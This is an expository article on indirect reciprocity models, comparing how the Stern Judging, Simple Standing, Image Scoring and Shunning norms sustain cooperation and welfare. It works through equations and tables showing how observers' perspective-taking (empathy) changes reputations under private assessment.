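# Which moral assessment norms maximise social welfare in indirect reciprocity, and how the answer depends on empathy

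## The helping game, reputations, four norms and empathy

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation. People help those who have a good reputation, and by helping they earn a good reputation themselves, which later brings them help from third parties. In direct reciprocity, a person returns a favour to whoever did it, which requires the same two people to meet repeatedly. Indirect reciprocity can work among strangers who will never meet again, so biologists, economists and psychologists treat it as a leading explanation of cooperation in large human societies.

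An assessment norm, or norm for short, is the rule observers use to turn what they see a person do into a reputation. Some norms are forgiving and others severe, and they lead to very different amounts of helping. The norm that leaves a population best off depends on how far observers can judge an act from the point of view of the person who did it, a capacity researchers call empathy.

### The donation game

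Most of the theory uses the donation game, in which a donor meets a recipient. The donor can either pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or refuse, in which case neither gains or loses anything. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019) brought empathy into these models in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, with b = 5 and c = 1.

With those values, helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. Everyone plays with everyone else, once in each role. Two people who help each other each gain 4, and two who refuse each other get 0. If only one of them helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 5. Refusing therefore leaves a person 1 better off whatever the other does, but two people who both refuse do worse than two who both help, which makes the game a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. Reputation changes the incentives because a donor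 who refuses today may be refused help by somebody else tomorrow.

The models usually allow three strategies. ALLC always helps and ALLD never does. DISC, the discriminator, helps recipients it sees as good and refuses those it sees as bad. (A fourth is conceivable, which helps only the bad, but Radzvilavicius and colleagues leave it out because it can never become common.)

A donor who means to help fails to do so with probability e1, the execution error, and an observer assigns a donor the wrong label with probability e2, the assessment error. Radzvilavicius and colleagues set both at 0.02 for their main calculations. In their model, a donor who means to refuse never helps by accident. A donor who means to help a good recipient earns a good label if the help goes through and the observer judges correctly, or if the help fails and the observer mislabels the donor. The probability of a good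 label is therefore (1 − e1)(1 − e2) + e1e2, or about 0.96.

### Why counting help is enough to measure welfare

Social welfare here means the average payoff in the population. Every act of help takes c from the donor and gives b to the recipient, so it raises the total payoff by b − c, which is 4 in the running example. A refusal adds nothing. Average payoff is therefore (b − c) times the cooperation rate, the share of encounters in which the donor helps.

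The same result comes out of the payoffs for the separate strategies. Let x be the share of ALLC players in the population, z the share of DISC players, and g the share of people whom an average observer sees as good. ALLC players mean to help every time, DISC players mean to help a fraction g of the time, and a fraction e1 of all that intended help fails. This gives

cooperation rate = (1 − e1)(x + zg)

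average payoff = (b − c)(1 − e1)(x + zg).

Suppose 20% of people play ALLC, 70% play DISC and 10% play ALLD, and g is 0.9. The cooperation rate is then 0.98 × (0.20 + 0.63), about 81%, and the average payoff is about 3.25. The maximum is 3.92, because 2% of intended help fails. The average doesn't show how payoffs differ between strategies (ALLD players receive help but never give it), but it is what the literature usually means by welfare.

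Since b − c is the same under every norm, ranking norms by cooperation also ranks them by welfare. This stops being true once judging others or learning their reputations reduces payoffs.

*When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) models discriminators who lose a small amount of payoff each time they look up an individual's reputation, but nothing if they rely on a stereotype of that person's group. When both kinds of information are public, a population of discriminators helps equally often whether it uses only individual reputations or only stereotypes. Its payoff is lower with individual reputations, though, because discriminators then incur the loss at every encounter.

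Assessment costs can also make cooperation collapse. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, considered discriminators who each pay k to maintain a shared assessment system. Other discriminators can use the same information without paying. They have the same reputations as the payers but save k, so they always earn more, the payers die out, and cooperation disappears along with the system. In one example b is 1.5, c is 1 and k is 0.3, so upkeep would take up more than half of the 0.5 that each act of help creates. Their remedy is to give non-payers a separate bad mark, which discriminators then take into account. The models that compare norms at different levels of empathy mostly assume that assessment is free.

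### The four norms

An observer can judge a donor by whether the donor helped and whether the recipient was good or bad. This gives four possible situations, and a norm labels the donor good or bad in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible norms. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) lists them all. Many make little sense as morals; one, for example, labels every donor bad whatever they do. Exactly four label a donor good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing to help one, and researchers mostly compare these four.

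| What the donor does | Stern Judging | Simple Standing | Image Scoring | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |

The top two rows are the same for every norm. The norms differ only in how they assess helping or refusing to help someone with a bad reputation. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes each norm by two numbers, one for helping a bad recipient and one for refusing.

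Under Stern Judging, which Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named in *Stern-Judging*, a donor earns a good reputation by helping a good recipient or refusing a bad one, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Simple Standing is the most lenient of the four norms, since a donor earns a bad reputation only by refusing a good recipient. Image Scoring, which some papers call Scoring, ignores the recipient's reputation and counts helping as good and refusing as bad. Shunning is the harshest, since a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether they help or refuse.

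Discriminators (DISC) refuse to help bad recipients, as in the bottom row. Under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, that refusal is justified and the discriminator stays good. Under Image Scoring and Shunning, the discriminator becomes bad, and other discriminators who then refuse to help that person become bad too. ALLC players help bad recipients, as in the row above, and so lose their good reputation under Stern Judging and Shunning but not under the other two norms.

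### Public and private reputations

The term "a good recipient" in the table is unambiguous when reputations are public, meaning that everyone holds the same opinion of any given individual. Much of the theory assumes this. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026), for example, a single observer watches each interaction and shares the verdict with the whole community. Mistakes still happen, but everyone shares them.

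Fast gossip or an institution that publishes ratings could produce something like public reputations. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, model an intermediate case by dividing the population into "gossip groups". Members of a group share one view of everybody, but different groups can disagree. With a single group, their model is the public one.

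Reputations are private when each observer keeps their own opinion of each person. A square grid can represent these opinions, with a row for every observer, a column for every person observed, and each cell marked good or bad. The rows are identical when reputations are public, but they can come to differ when reputations are private, even if everyone follows the same norm. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, explain that this happens because observers make independent errors and may have watched the same person on different occasions.

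One disagreement can also lead to others. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki illustrate this with three people who all begin by thinking well of each other. The second helps the first, but the third misjudges this and marks the second as bad. The third then refuses to help the second. The first and second still think the second is good, so they see the refusal as unprovoked and mark the third as bad.

Observers can disagree fairly often even in a population where most people have good reputations. If each observer independently sees any given person as good with probability 0.9, two observers will disagree about that person 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

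### Alice, Bob and Chloe

Under three of the four norms, the assessment of a donor depends on whether the recipient is good or bad. When opinions are private, people may disagree about the recipient, and the norms don't specify whose opinion should count. Masuda and Santos (2019), in *A mathematical look at empathy*, illustrate the problem with three characters. Alice declines to help Bob because she thinks he is bad. Chloe, who is watching, thinks Bob is good, and must decide whether to judge Alice by her own opinion of Bob or by Alice's.

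Chloe can judge Alice using her own opinion of Bob. Radzvilavicius and colleagues call this egocentric judgement. Chloe thinks Bob is good, so she sees Alice as having refused to help a good person, which earns Alice a bad reputation under all four norms.

Chloe can instead use Alice's opinion of Bob. Alice then refused to help a bad person, which is the bottom row of the table, where the norms differ. Stern Judging and Simple Standing now make Alice good. She stays bad under Image Scoring, which considers only whether she helped, and under Shunning, which counts any dealings with a bad person as bad. Masuda and Santos have Chloe forgive Alice once she sees things Alice's way, but this happens only under Stern Judging and Simple Standing.

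In the opposite misunderstanding, Alice thinks Bob is good and helps him, while Chloe thinks he is bad. This is just as common between two randomly chosen people. Both cases appear below, assuming no errors.

| Chloe's norm | Alice refuses Bob: Chloe uses her own view | Alice refuses Bob: Chloe uses Alice's view | Alice helps Bob: Chloe uses her own view | Alice helps Bob: Chloe uses Alice's view |
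|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | bad | good | bad | good |
| Simple Standing | bad | good | good | good |
| Image Scoring | bad | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad | bad | good |

Alice faithfully follows the discriminator strategy in both cases. Under Stern Judging, an egocentric Chloe condemns her both times, and adopting Alice's view reverses both verdicts. Adopting that view reverses only the condemnation of Alice's refusal under Simple Standing, only the condemnation of her help under Shunning, and neither verdict under Image Scoring. Private disagreement can therefore do the most harm under Stern Judging, where empathy can also help the most.

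### What E measures

Real observers might sometimes take Alice's perspective. Radzvilavicius and colleagues therefore define empathy, E, as the probability that an observer judges a donor by the donor's view of the recipient rather than their own. Chloe always judges egocentrically at E = 0 and always uses Alice's view at E = 1.

Take the refusal again, under Stern Judging. If Chloe uses Alice's view she calls Alice good unless she makes an assessment error, and if she uses her own view she calls Alice good only by making one. The probability that Alice comes out good is

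E(1 − e2) + (1 − E)e2.

With e2 = 0.02, that is 2% at E = 0, 50% at E = 0.5 and 98% at E = 1. Under Image Scoring or Shunning, it is 2% at every level of E.

When reputations are public, Alice and Chloe have the same opinion of Bob, so E makes no difference. When reputations are private and E = 1, they may still disagree about Bob, but their disagreement does not affect what Chloe thinks of Alice. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that their equations at E = 1 match those derived earlier for public reputations, so the older results also describe a fully empathetic population.

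Empathy (E) here means perspective-taking, the cognitive ability to work out how a situation looks to somebody else. It doesn't involve sharing someone's feelings or being moved to help them, which is what the word often means in ordinary use. Under Stern Judging, Chloe at E = 1 approves of Alice's leaving Bob without help, but she need not feel anything for Alice or feel sorry for Bob. She also keeps her own view of Bob, so as a discriminator she would help him if she met him herself.

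Masuda and Santos reasonably ask how Chloe is supposed to know what Alice thinks of Bob. In the model, she knows Alice's opinion accurately and without effort. Radzvilavicius and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that perspective-taking requires mental effort and that people often guess each other's views wrongly. If that effort were subtracted from payoffs, a more empathetic population could help more and still gain less than its cooperation rate suggests. Radzvilavicius and colleagues also point out that a donor could lie. Under Stern Judging or Simple Standing, a donor who never wanted to give up c could claim a low opinion of every recipient, and a fully empathetic observer who believed the claim would keep calling that donor good.

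## Searches across norms when reputations are public

When everyone agrees on reputations, Stern Judging has performed best of the four norms. Researchers started with Image Scoring, found that it could not sustain cooperation, and came to favour Stern Judging after searching larger and larger sets of alternatives by computer.

### Image Scoring and its defect

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave every person a score that everyone else could see. The score started at zero, rose by one when the person helped and fell by one when the person refused. Each person also had a strategy, a number k, and helped only recipients with a score of at least k. Someone with k = −5 helped everybody, and someone with k = 6 helped nobody, because the maximum score was 5.

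In their simulation, 100 players played 125 donation games per generation, about 2.5 each. Helping gave the recipient b = 1 and took c = 0.1 from the donor. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations everyone had k = 0, meaning they helped anyone who had helped at least as often as refused.

This success didn't last when offspring could occasionally mutate to a different strategy. Instead, the population cycled endlessly. Discriminators replaced defectors, and then ALLC players spread among the discriminators by chance, because the two strategies do equally well when there are no defectors to refuse. Defectors returned once there were enough ALLC players to exploit. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without ALLC.

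Errors make discriminators worse off. Some people now have bad reputations even though nobody is a defector, and discriminators lose their own good reputations by refusing to help them, as Nowak and Sigmund pointed out. An ALLC player in the same position helps and keeps a good reputation. *A tale of two defectors* (2003) concluded that, with errors, indirect reciprocity can't be based on Image Scoring but can be based on "standing", which also takes into account why a donor refused.

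*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) quantifies the defect. If everyone is a discriminator and the norm ignores the donor's earlier reputation, as all four of our norms do, a good reputation is worth exactly b more than a bad one. This is because a reputation lasts until its owner next acts as a donor, and on average the owner is a recipient once before then.

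Helping is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a good label by enough. Leaving aside help that fails, the condition is

(chance of a good label after helping − chance after refusing) × b > c.

Discriminators need this condition to hold for good recipients and fail for bad ones. Under Image Scoring, the difference in brackets is 1 − 2e2 for both, so the condition holds for both or for neither. With b = 5, c = 1 and e2 = 0.02, helping takes 1 from the donor's payoff and adds 4.8 on average, whoever the recipient is. A discriminator would do better to help everyone, which is why ALLC can invade.

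The other three norms pass this test. Helping a bad recipient damages the donor's reputation under Stern Judging and makes no difference to it under Simple Standing or Shunning, so refusing saves c and never leaves the donor with a worse reputation than helping would. Stability does not guarantee high welfare, however. Discriminators are stable under Shunning, but they lose their good reputations so often that the population helps far less than it could. Glynatsi and colleagues note that stable norms can support any level of cooperation.

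Observers who consider only whether the donor helped can at best make all strategies earn the same payoff. They do this by excusing a refusal with probability 1 − c/((1 − 2e2)b), about 79% in the example. Defectors then have no advantage over discriminators, but selection does not remove them.

### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa made the first systematic search in their 2004 and 2006 papers. They let donors consider both their own reputation and the recipient's, which gives 16 possible strategies. Observers could consider the donor's action and both reputations, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible norms and 4,096 combinations of strategy and norm.

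Eight of the tested combinations of assessment norm and action rule keep cooperation high despite errors and are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare newcomer with any other strategy earns less than the residents. The literature calls them the "leading eight".

The leading eight norms share three rules. Helping a good recipient makes a donor good, refusing a good recipient makes a donor bad, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The third rule excludes Image Scoring and Shunning. Together, the rules leave three verdicts open, all for cases where the recipient is bad, and each of the 2³ = 8 ways of filling them in gives one of the leading eight. Glynatsi and colleagues set them out as follows.

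| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Standing | good | good | bad |
| L2, Consistent Standing | bad | good | bad |
| L3, Simple Standing | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | good |
| L5 | bad | good | good |
| L6, Stern Judging | bad | bad | good |
| L7, Staying | good | bad | bad |
| L8, Judging | bad | bad | bad |

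Only Simple Standing and Stern Judging can be applied without knowing the donor's own reputation; the other six norms require observers to remember it. The strategies also differ slightly. Under L1 and L2, a donor with a bad reputation helps everyone, while under L3 to L8 such a donor is a discriminator and helps only recipients with good reputations.

When errors are rare, people under any of the eight norms help one another almost all the time, so the norms are nearly tied on welfare. Simple Standing and Stern Judging are exactly tied, with or without errors, as long as everyone is a discriminator. The two differ only in how they judge donors who help bad recipients, which discriminators never do. To separate the norms, researchers had to study populations in which other strategies keep appearing.

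### Tribes in competition

Pacheco and colleagues simulated the evolution of the norms themselves in 64 tribes of 64 people. Each tribe had one of the same 256 norms, and both norms and strategies were random at the start. In each generation, each member of a tribe played once with every other member, and people then copied the strategies of fellow members who had earned more.

Tribes occasionally came into conflict, and the tribe with the higher average payoff tended to win. The losing tribe's norm then shifted towards the winner's, one verdict at a time, and a few members of the winning tribe moved into the losing one. The researchers ran the simulation for 9,000 generations, recorded the next 1,000, and repeated this process 500 times for each value of b.

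Evolution settled on Stern Judging both when tribes compared average payoffs and when they fought a "war of attrition", in which richer tribes could hold out for longer. The form of conflict affected only how quickly this happened. Stern Judging ignores the donor's earlier reputation, although most of the available norms took it into account.

The conflict between tribes is quite close to a contest in welfare, since average payoff decides which tribe wins. But immigrants also brought in strategies from elsewhere, and Pacheco and colleagues suggest that some norms that do well in isolation fail for this reason. They also held each norm fixed and let all 16 strategies compete under it, without tribal conflict. Stern Judging did better than the other norms over a wide range of b. Standing and Simple Standing performed very similarly, and Image Scoring did considerably worse.

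Their explanation is that Stern Judging is never ambiguous. In every encounter, one of the donor's two moves earns a good reputation and the other earns a bad one, so anyone can regain or lose a good reputation at the next opportunity. Simple Standing lacks this property because it judges a donor who meets a bad recipient as good whether or not they help.

One limit of the design is that norms are inherited one verdict at a time, which Pacheco and colleagues call artificial. Another is that errors were very rare in their simulations, at one in a thousand, compared with one in fifty in Radzvilavicius and colleagues' work on empathy.

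### Longer memories and simpler rules

Stern Judging had succeeded against only 16 strategies and might not be stable against more. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, therefore let people also remember the recipient's previous reputation, which raises the number of norms to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 and the number of strategies to 256. They simulated evolution under every norm, with 50 people, b = 5, c = 1 and errors of 1%, and measured how often people helped.

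Only about 0.2% of the norms gave cooperation above 90%, compared with about 2% of the original 256. Stern Judging was still among them, but Simple Standing was not. The successful norms all judged donors in a similar way when the recipient's reputation had been the same for two rounds. If the recipient had stayed good, donors became good by helping and bad by refusing. If the recipient had stayed bad, good donors remained good by refusing and became bad by helping.

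Of the leading eight, L2, L5, L6 and L8 fit this pattern. They are the four in the table under which a good donor becomes bad by helping a bad recipient. Simple Standing's leniency rules it out here, although that leniency seems harmless when everyone is a discriminator.

Santos and colleagues also measured how complicated each norm is, by counting the conditions in the shortest logical formula for earning a good reputation. Image Scoring has one ("the donor helped"). Simple Standing has two ("the donor helped, or the recipient was bad"). Stern Judging has four ("the donor helped and the recipient was good, or the donor refused and the recipient was bad"). The most complicated norms have 32. No norm with more than four conditions produced more cooperation than Stern Judging, and every norm with fewer produced much less.

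They then deducted from each person's payoff an amount proportional to the complexity of their strategy. As with assessment costs, this means that populations that cooperate equally can differ in welfare. Stern Judging did well here too, because people end up using simple strategies under it. A discriminator needs to know only whether the recipient is good. Santos and colleagues add, drawing on their 2016 work on small-scale societies, that the norm keeps its lead in populations of different sizes.

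Not every extension of the model leads so clearly to the same result. *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations* (Murase, Kim and Baek, 2021) added a "neutral" reputation between good and bad. This produced more than thirty billion possible norms, which took a supercomputer to search. The rankings here assume that reputations are either good or bad.

### How much error the norms can stand

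Ohtsuki and Iwasa's result applies when errors are small. Glynatsi and colleagues derived exact conditions for errors of any size, including a kind the earlier models mostly left out, in which observers mistake a refusal for help (a defector has every reason to encourage this). If d is the probability of that mistake, discriminators are stable under Stern Judging when

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2e2)(1 − e1)(1 − d)].

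b must be at least 1.06 times c when e1 and e2 are 0.02 and d is zero, and at least 1.54 times c when all three error rates are 0.1. In the running example, b is five times c, well above both thresholds.

Simple Standing keeps deviants out under the same conditions as Stern Judging. This doesn't fit easily with the usual account of Stern Judging as the more robust norm, and Glynatsi and colleagues say that the size of the stable region can't explain its success in simulations. They offer another explanation. With all three error rates at 10%, they compared residents with newcomers using each of the 15 other strategies, and found that newcomers fell further behind on average under Stern Judging. This larger gap would matter in a simulation where mutants arrive all the time and chance plays a part.

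The most stable of the eight is L7, Staying, not Stern Judging. Under Staying, a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps the reputation they already had. A bad reputation therefore lasts longer, which makes a good one more valuable. If 90% of people are good and e2 is 0.02, a good reputation is worth about 1.11b under Staying, compared with b under Stern Judging. People have more to lose by refusing a good recipient, so cooperation can survive at a lower b or with more errors.

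So the case for Stern Judging rests mainly on evolutionary simulations, in which a population is more likely to settle on helping, and to keep helping, than under Simple Standing. Once a population of discriminators has settled, the two norms give the same welfare.

### Beyond the donation game

People also cooperate in situations other than one person helping another. Peña and colleagues tested norms across three families of games in which two players act at the same time and their combined payoff is highest when both cooperate. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, which includes the donation game. The second is the snowdrift game, in which the best reply to a partner who defects is to cooperate, as when two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. The third is the stag hunt, in which each player does best by doing the same as the other.

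Their norms could use the reputations and actions of both players, which again gives 65,536 possible norms. Combining these with 16 strategies gives 1,048,576 "moral systems". For each system, they calculated how often people cooperate and the share of possible payoffs for which the strategy resists every alternative. With both kinds of error at 2%, 1,024 systems were both highly cooperative and highly stable, and were clearly separated from the rest.

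In all 1,024, people with a good reputation cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, and the norm is what Peña and colleagues call consistent. A norm is consistent with a strategy if, whenever the partner follows the strategy, a person gets a good reputation by following it too and a bad one by departing from it.

Stern Judging is consistent with the discriminator strategy because donors are judged good exactly when they act as a discriminator would. Simple Standing is not, because a donor who helps a bad recipient departs from the strategy but is still judged good. Judging (L8) is also inconsistent, because a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient follows the strategy but is still judged bad. Of the leading eight, only L2 and L6 pass this test.

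Consistency matters because people use reputations to decide whom to cooperate with. If another strategy earns a good reputation at least as often as the residents' own, it receives the same cooperation and may spread. Peña and colleagues found, for instance, that ALLC can invade in stag hunts under L1, L3, L4 and L7, the norms that allow good people to cooperate with bad ones. It cannot invade under L2, L5, L6 and L8, the same four norms that fit the pattern Santos and colleagues found by a quite different method.

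Stern Judging has a weakness in some snowdrift games, which arises when two people with bad reputations meet. Write R for the payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, S for cooperating alone and T for defecting alone. A discriminator in such a meeting defects, gets P, and earns a good reputation for defecting against a bad partner. In the next round, the discriminator will probably meet a good partner and get R.

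Now suppose the newcomer is a "contrite discriminator", who cooperates with everyone while their own reputation is bad. They cooperate with a bad partner who defects, so they get S, and they stay bad because Stern Judging assigns a bad reputation to anyone who cooperates with a bad partner. In the next round they cooperate with a good partner who defects against them, so they get S again but become good. Over the two rounds, the contrite player earns 2S and the discriminator earns R + P. If 2S is larger, the contrite strategy spreads.

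For example, when T = 10, R = 9, S = 7 and P = 0, contrition earns 14 and ordinary discrimination earns 9. Peña and colleagues' results imply that, when errors are very rare, Stern Judging is stable in all the prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts they considered and in two-thirds of the snowdrift games, by area in payoff space.

L2 has no such gap. It uses the contrite strategy, and its norm gives a bad person credit for cooperating with another bad person. It is the only one of the leading eight that is stable in every game they considered. Contrition seems to need a norm that gives this credit. Nowak and Sigmund had already tested donors who help anybody when their own score is low, but they did so under Image Scoring. People helped in 70% of encounters, but unconditional defectors benefited from the indiscriminate help and became the most common single strategy.

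None of this changes the ranking for the donation game, where S is −c and P is zero. 2S can therefore never exceed R + P, and all of the leading eight remain stable throughout the prisoner's dilemmas. In the wider search, Stern Judging also does better than Simple Standing across different kinds of interaction, so the preference for it no longer depends only on the results of particular simulations.

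### Image Scoring with neighbours

Image Scoring's flaw arises when indirect reciprocity operates alone, but most people also interact repeatedly with friends. *A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) divides a large population into small neighbourhoods. Each person plays with a neighbour with some probability, and otherwise with a stranger. With neighbours, people play tit-for-tat, cooperating if the neighbour cooperated in their last local game. With strangers, they are discriminators. Everyone has a public reputation under Image Scoring, and their behaviour towards neighbours affects it.

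ALLC has an advantage among strangers, for the reason given above, but does worse among neighbours, because it goes on cooperating where tit-for-tat would stop. ALLC therefore can't invade if games with neighbours are common enough. But ALLD can invade if they are too common, because a single defector eventually ends all cooperation in the neighbourhood, and the neighbours then get bad reputations with strangers too. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that there is usually an intermediate frequency of local games at which neither can invade.

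For neighbourhoods of two, such a range exists whenever b/c is greater than 1/[(1 − 2e2)(1 − e1)]. Stern Judging and Simple Standing have the same threshold when observers never mistake a refusal for help. When both error rates are 10%, the threshold is about 1.39.

This result restores some of the case for Image Scoring. However, the right amount of local play depends on the payoffs and the errors, and the arrangement can fail altogether in larger neighbourhoods. The test is also easier than the ones above because it covers only ALLC and ALLD, not every possible strategy, and compares each newcomer only with their neighbours.

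Stable strategies also don't necessarily produce high welfare here. Kawakatsu and colleagues then varied how people treat a neighbour whose local conduct and public reputation conflict. People cooperated most, and so earned most, under the forgiving rule of cooperating if either was favourable. With few errors, or with neighbourhoods of three, the strict strategies were the ones that failed to keep both invaders out, so forgiveness often didn't reduce stability.

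### One opinion of each person

Every search described here assumes that observers agree. Pacheco and colleagues point out that observers have no reason to trust a single witness's verdict unless everyone follows the same norm. Kawakatsu and colleagues assume agreement only about strangers. Glynatsi and colleagues call the assumption a strong idealisation but defend it as a reference point.

Nowak and Sigmund had already relaxed the assumption of public reputations in 1998. In one version of their model, about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act, and no one else changed their opinion of the donor. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Much of that decline probably reflects missing information, since a smaller share of a larger group sees any given act. People could also hold conflicting opinions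 of the same person, which may have contributed to the decline.

Stern Judging should perform as well under full empathy as it does under public reputations, because the equations are the same. Its results under public reputations are much weaker evidence about how it performs when observers rely on their own opinions. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) described the stability of cooperation among such observers as still an open question.

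## Calculating reputations at each level of empathy

In a population of discriminators, people help each other as often as they think well of each other. Radzvilavicius and colleagues wrote equations for this frequency at any level of empathy. If everyone is a discriminator and stays one, the equations are short enough to solve by hand, and any difference in welfare comes from the norm alone.

### Two opinions of one recipient

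Let g be the share of all opinions that are good. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen person thinks well of another. When an observer judges a donor, both of them have an opinion of the recipient. They both see the recipient as good with probability g2 and both see the recipient as bad with probability b2. With probability d2 = g − g2, the donor sees the recipient as good and the observer sees the recipient as bad. The reverse is just as likely, so g2 + b2 + 2d2 = 1. (Radzvilavicius and colleagues call d2 the probability of disagreement, but it covers only one direction, and the total is twice as large.)

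In their model, each observer judges a donor on a different act, so opinions are independent. With only discriminators, this gives g2 = g², d2 = g(1 − g) and b2 = (1 − g)². In *We both think you did wrong*, Krellner and Han (2023) found in simulations that agreement is close to these values when only one person watches each act.

Errors enter through e2 and through

ε = (1 − e1)(1 − e2) + e1e2.

ε is the probability that a donor who means to help gets a good label from an observer who approves of helping. If the observer disapproves of helping, the same donor gets a good label only if exactly one of the two errors occurs, which has probability 1 − ε. With both error rates at 0.02, ε is 0.9608.

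### The equation for Stern Judging

Under Stern Judging, a discriminator's chance of a good label in each situation is as follows.

| Opinions of the recipient | Probability | Donor means to | Good label if observer uses own view | Good label if observer uses donor's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | g2 | help | ε | ε |
| Donor good, observer bad | d2 | help | 1 − ε | ε |
| Donor bad, observer good | d2 | refuse | e2 | 1 − e2 |
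| Both bad | b2 | refuse | 1 − e2 | 1 − e2 |

The observer uses the donor's view with probability E. Multiplying each chance by its probability and adding up gives

g = E[εg + (1 − e2)(1 − g)] + (1 − E)[εg2 + (1 − ε + e2)d2 + (1 − e2)b2].

The first bracket is shorter because it doesn't depend on the observer's own opinion. The donor thinks well of the recipient with probability g2 + d2, which equals g, and badly with probability 1 − g.

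The left side is also g, because the equation describes a population in which new labels replace old ones without changing the share that are good. The right side is greater than g when g is 0 and less than g when g is 1. Because the right side is at most quadratic in g, the two sides are equal at exactly one value in between, and the population moves towards that value from either side. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, proved the same for populations that also contain ALLC and ALLD players, both with public reputations and with egocentric judgement.

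### The other norms

The other equations differ only in how observers judge a donor whose recipient they consider bad. For Simple Standing,

g = E[εg + (1 − e2)(1 − g)] + (1 − E)[εg2 + d2 + (1 − e2)b2].

The d2 term combines both kinds of disagreement. An egocentric observer who thinks the recipient is bad approves of the donor's help with probability 1 − e2, and one who thinks the recipient is good approves of the donor's refusal only by mistake, with probability e2. These probabilities add up to 1, so d2 appears without a coefficient.

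Shunning allows a good label for dealing with a bad recipient only by mistake, so

g = E[εg + e2(1 − g)] + (1 − E)[εg2 + 2e2d2 + e2b2].

Image Scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, which removes E altogether:

g = εg + e2(1 − g).

### Why full empathy matches public reputations

Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, studied the same norms with one representative observer whose verdict everyone shares. Their equation for discriminators under Stern Judging and Simple Standing is

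g = εg + (1 − e2)(1 − g),

which is what remains of both equations above at E = 1. For Shunning and Image Scoring, the last factor but one is e2 instead of 1 − e2, again as at E = 1.

This is because the donor and observer rely on the same opinion of the recipient in both cases. A fully empathetic observer uses the donor's opinion. The shared opinion is good with probability g, and a discriminator who acts on it without error does what the observer expects of someone with that opinion.

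ALLC and ALLD players act the same whatever they think of the recipient. The probability that the recipient is seen as good is therefore g whether the observer uses their own view or the donor's, so the equations for these players don't contain E.

### Solutions with 2% errors

At E = 1 the equations are linear. Stern Judging and Simple Standing both give

g = (1 − e2)/(2 − ε − e2) = 0.98/1.0192 = 0.962,

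and Shunning gives

g = e2/(1 − ε + e2) = 0.02/0.0592 = 0.338,

which is also the value for Image Scoring at every E. Below E = 1, the other three norms give quadratic equations, whose solutions between 0 and 1 appear here along with the values at full empathy.

| Share of good opinions, g | E = 0 | E = 0.25 | E = 0.5 | E = 0.75 | E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 0.500 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.932 | 0.962 |
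| Simple Standing | 0.833 | 0.898 | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.962 |
| Image Scoring | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Shunning | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.338 |

When everyone is a discriminator, the cooperation rate is 0.98g. At b = 5 and c = 1, the average payoff is four times that rate.

| Cooperation rate and average payoff | E = 0 | E = 0.5 | E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 49%, 1.96 | 82%, 3.27 | 94%, 3.77 |
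| Simple Standing | 82%, 3.27 | 91%, 3.66 | 94%, 3.77 |
| Image Scoring | 33%, 1.32 | 33%, 1.32 | 33%, 1.32 |
| Shunning | 2%, 0.08 | 4%, 0.15 | 33%, 1.32 |

Going from full empathy to none costs a Stern Judging population almost half its welfare. Under Simple Standing the loss is about 13%.

Empathy also raises the share of good opinions under Shunning, but nearly all of the increase occurs when E is close to 1. Even at E = 0.9, only 14% of opinions are good. At E = 0, a donor can earn a good label only by helping someone whom both the donor and the observer consider good. This almost never happens, so nearly all the remaining good labels are mistakes.

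Welfare can be low even when people mostly agree about reputations. Two people disagree about a third person with probability 2g(1 − g), which at E = 0 is 50% under Stern Judging, 28% under Simple Standing and 4% under Shunning. People agree under Shunning because they think badly of almost everyone.

### Exactly one half

Stern Judging's value at E = 0 is exactly one half, and the error rates make no difference to it. If g is ½, then g2, d2 and b2 are each ¼, and the right side of the equation becomes

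¼[ε + (1 − ε + e2) + (1 − e2)] = ½.

Both ε and e2 cancel. The quadratic's second solution, (1 − e2)/(ε − e2), is greater than 1 whenever there are errors (1.04 in the example), so it can't be a share of opinions.

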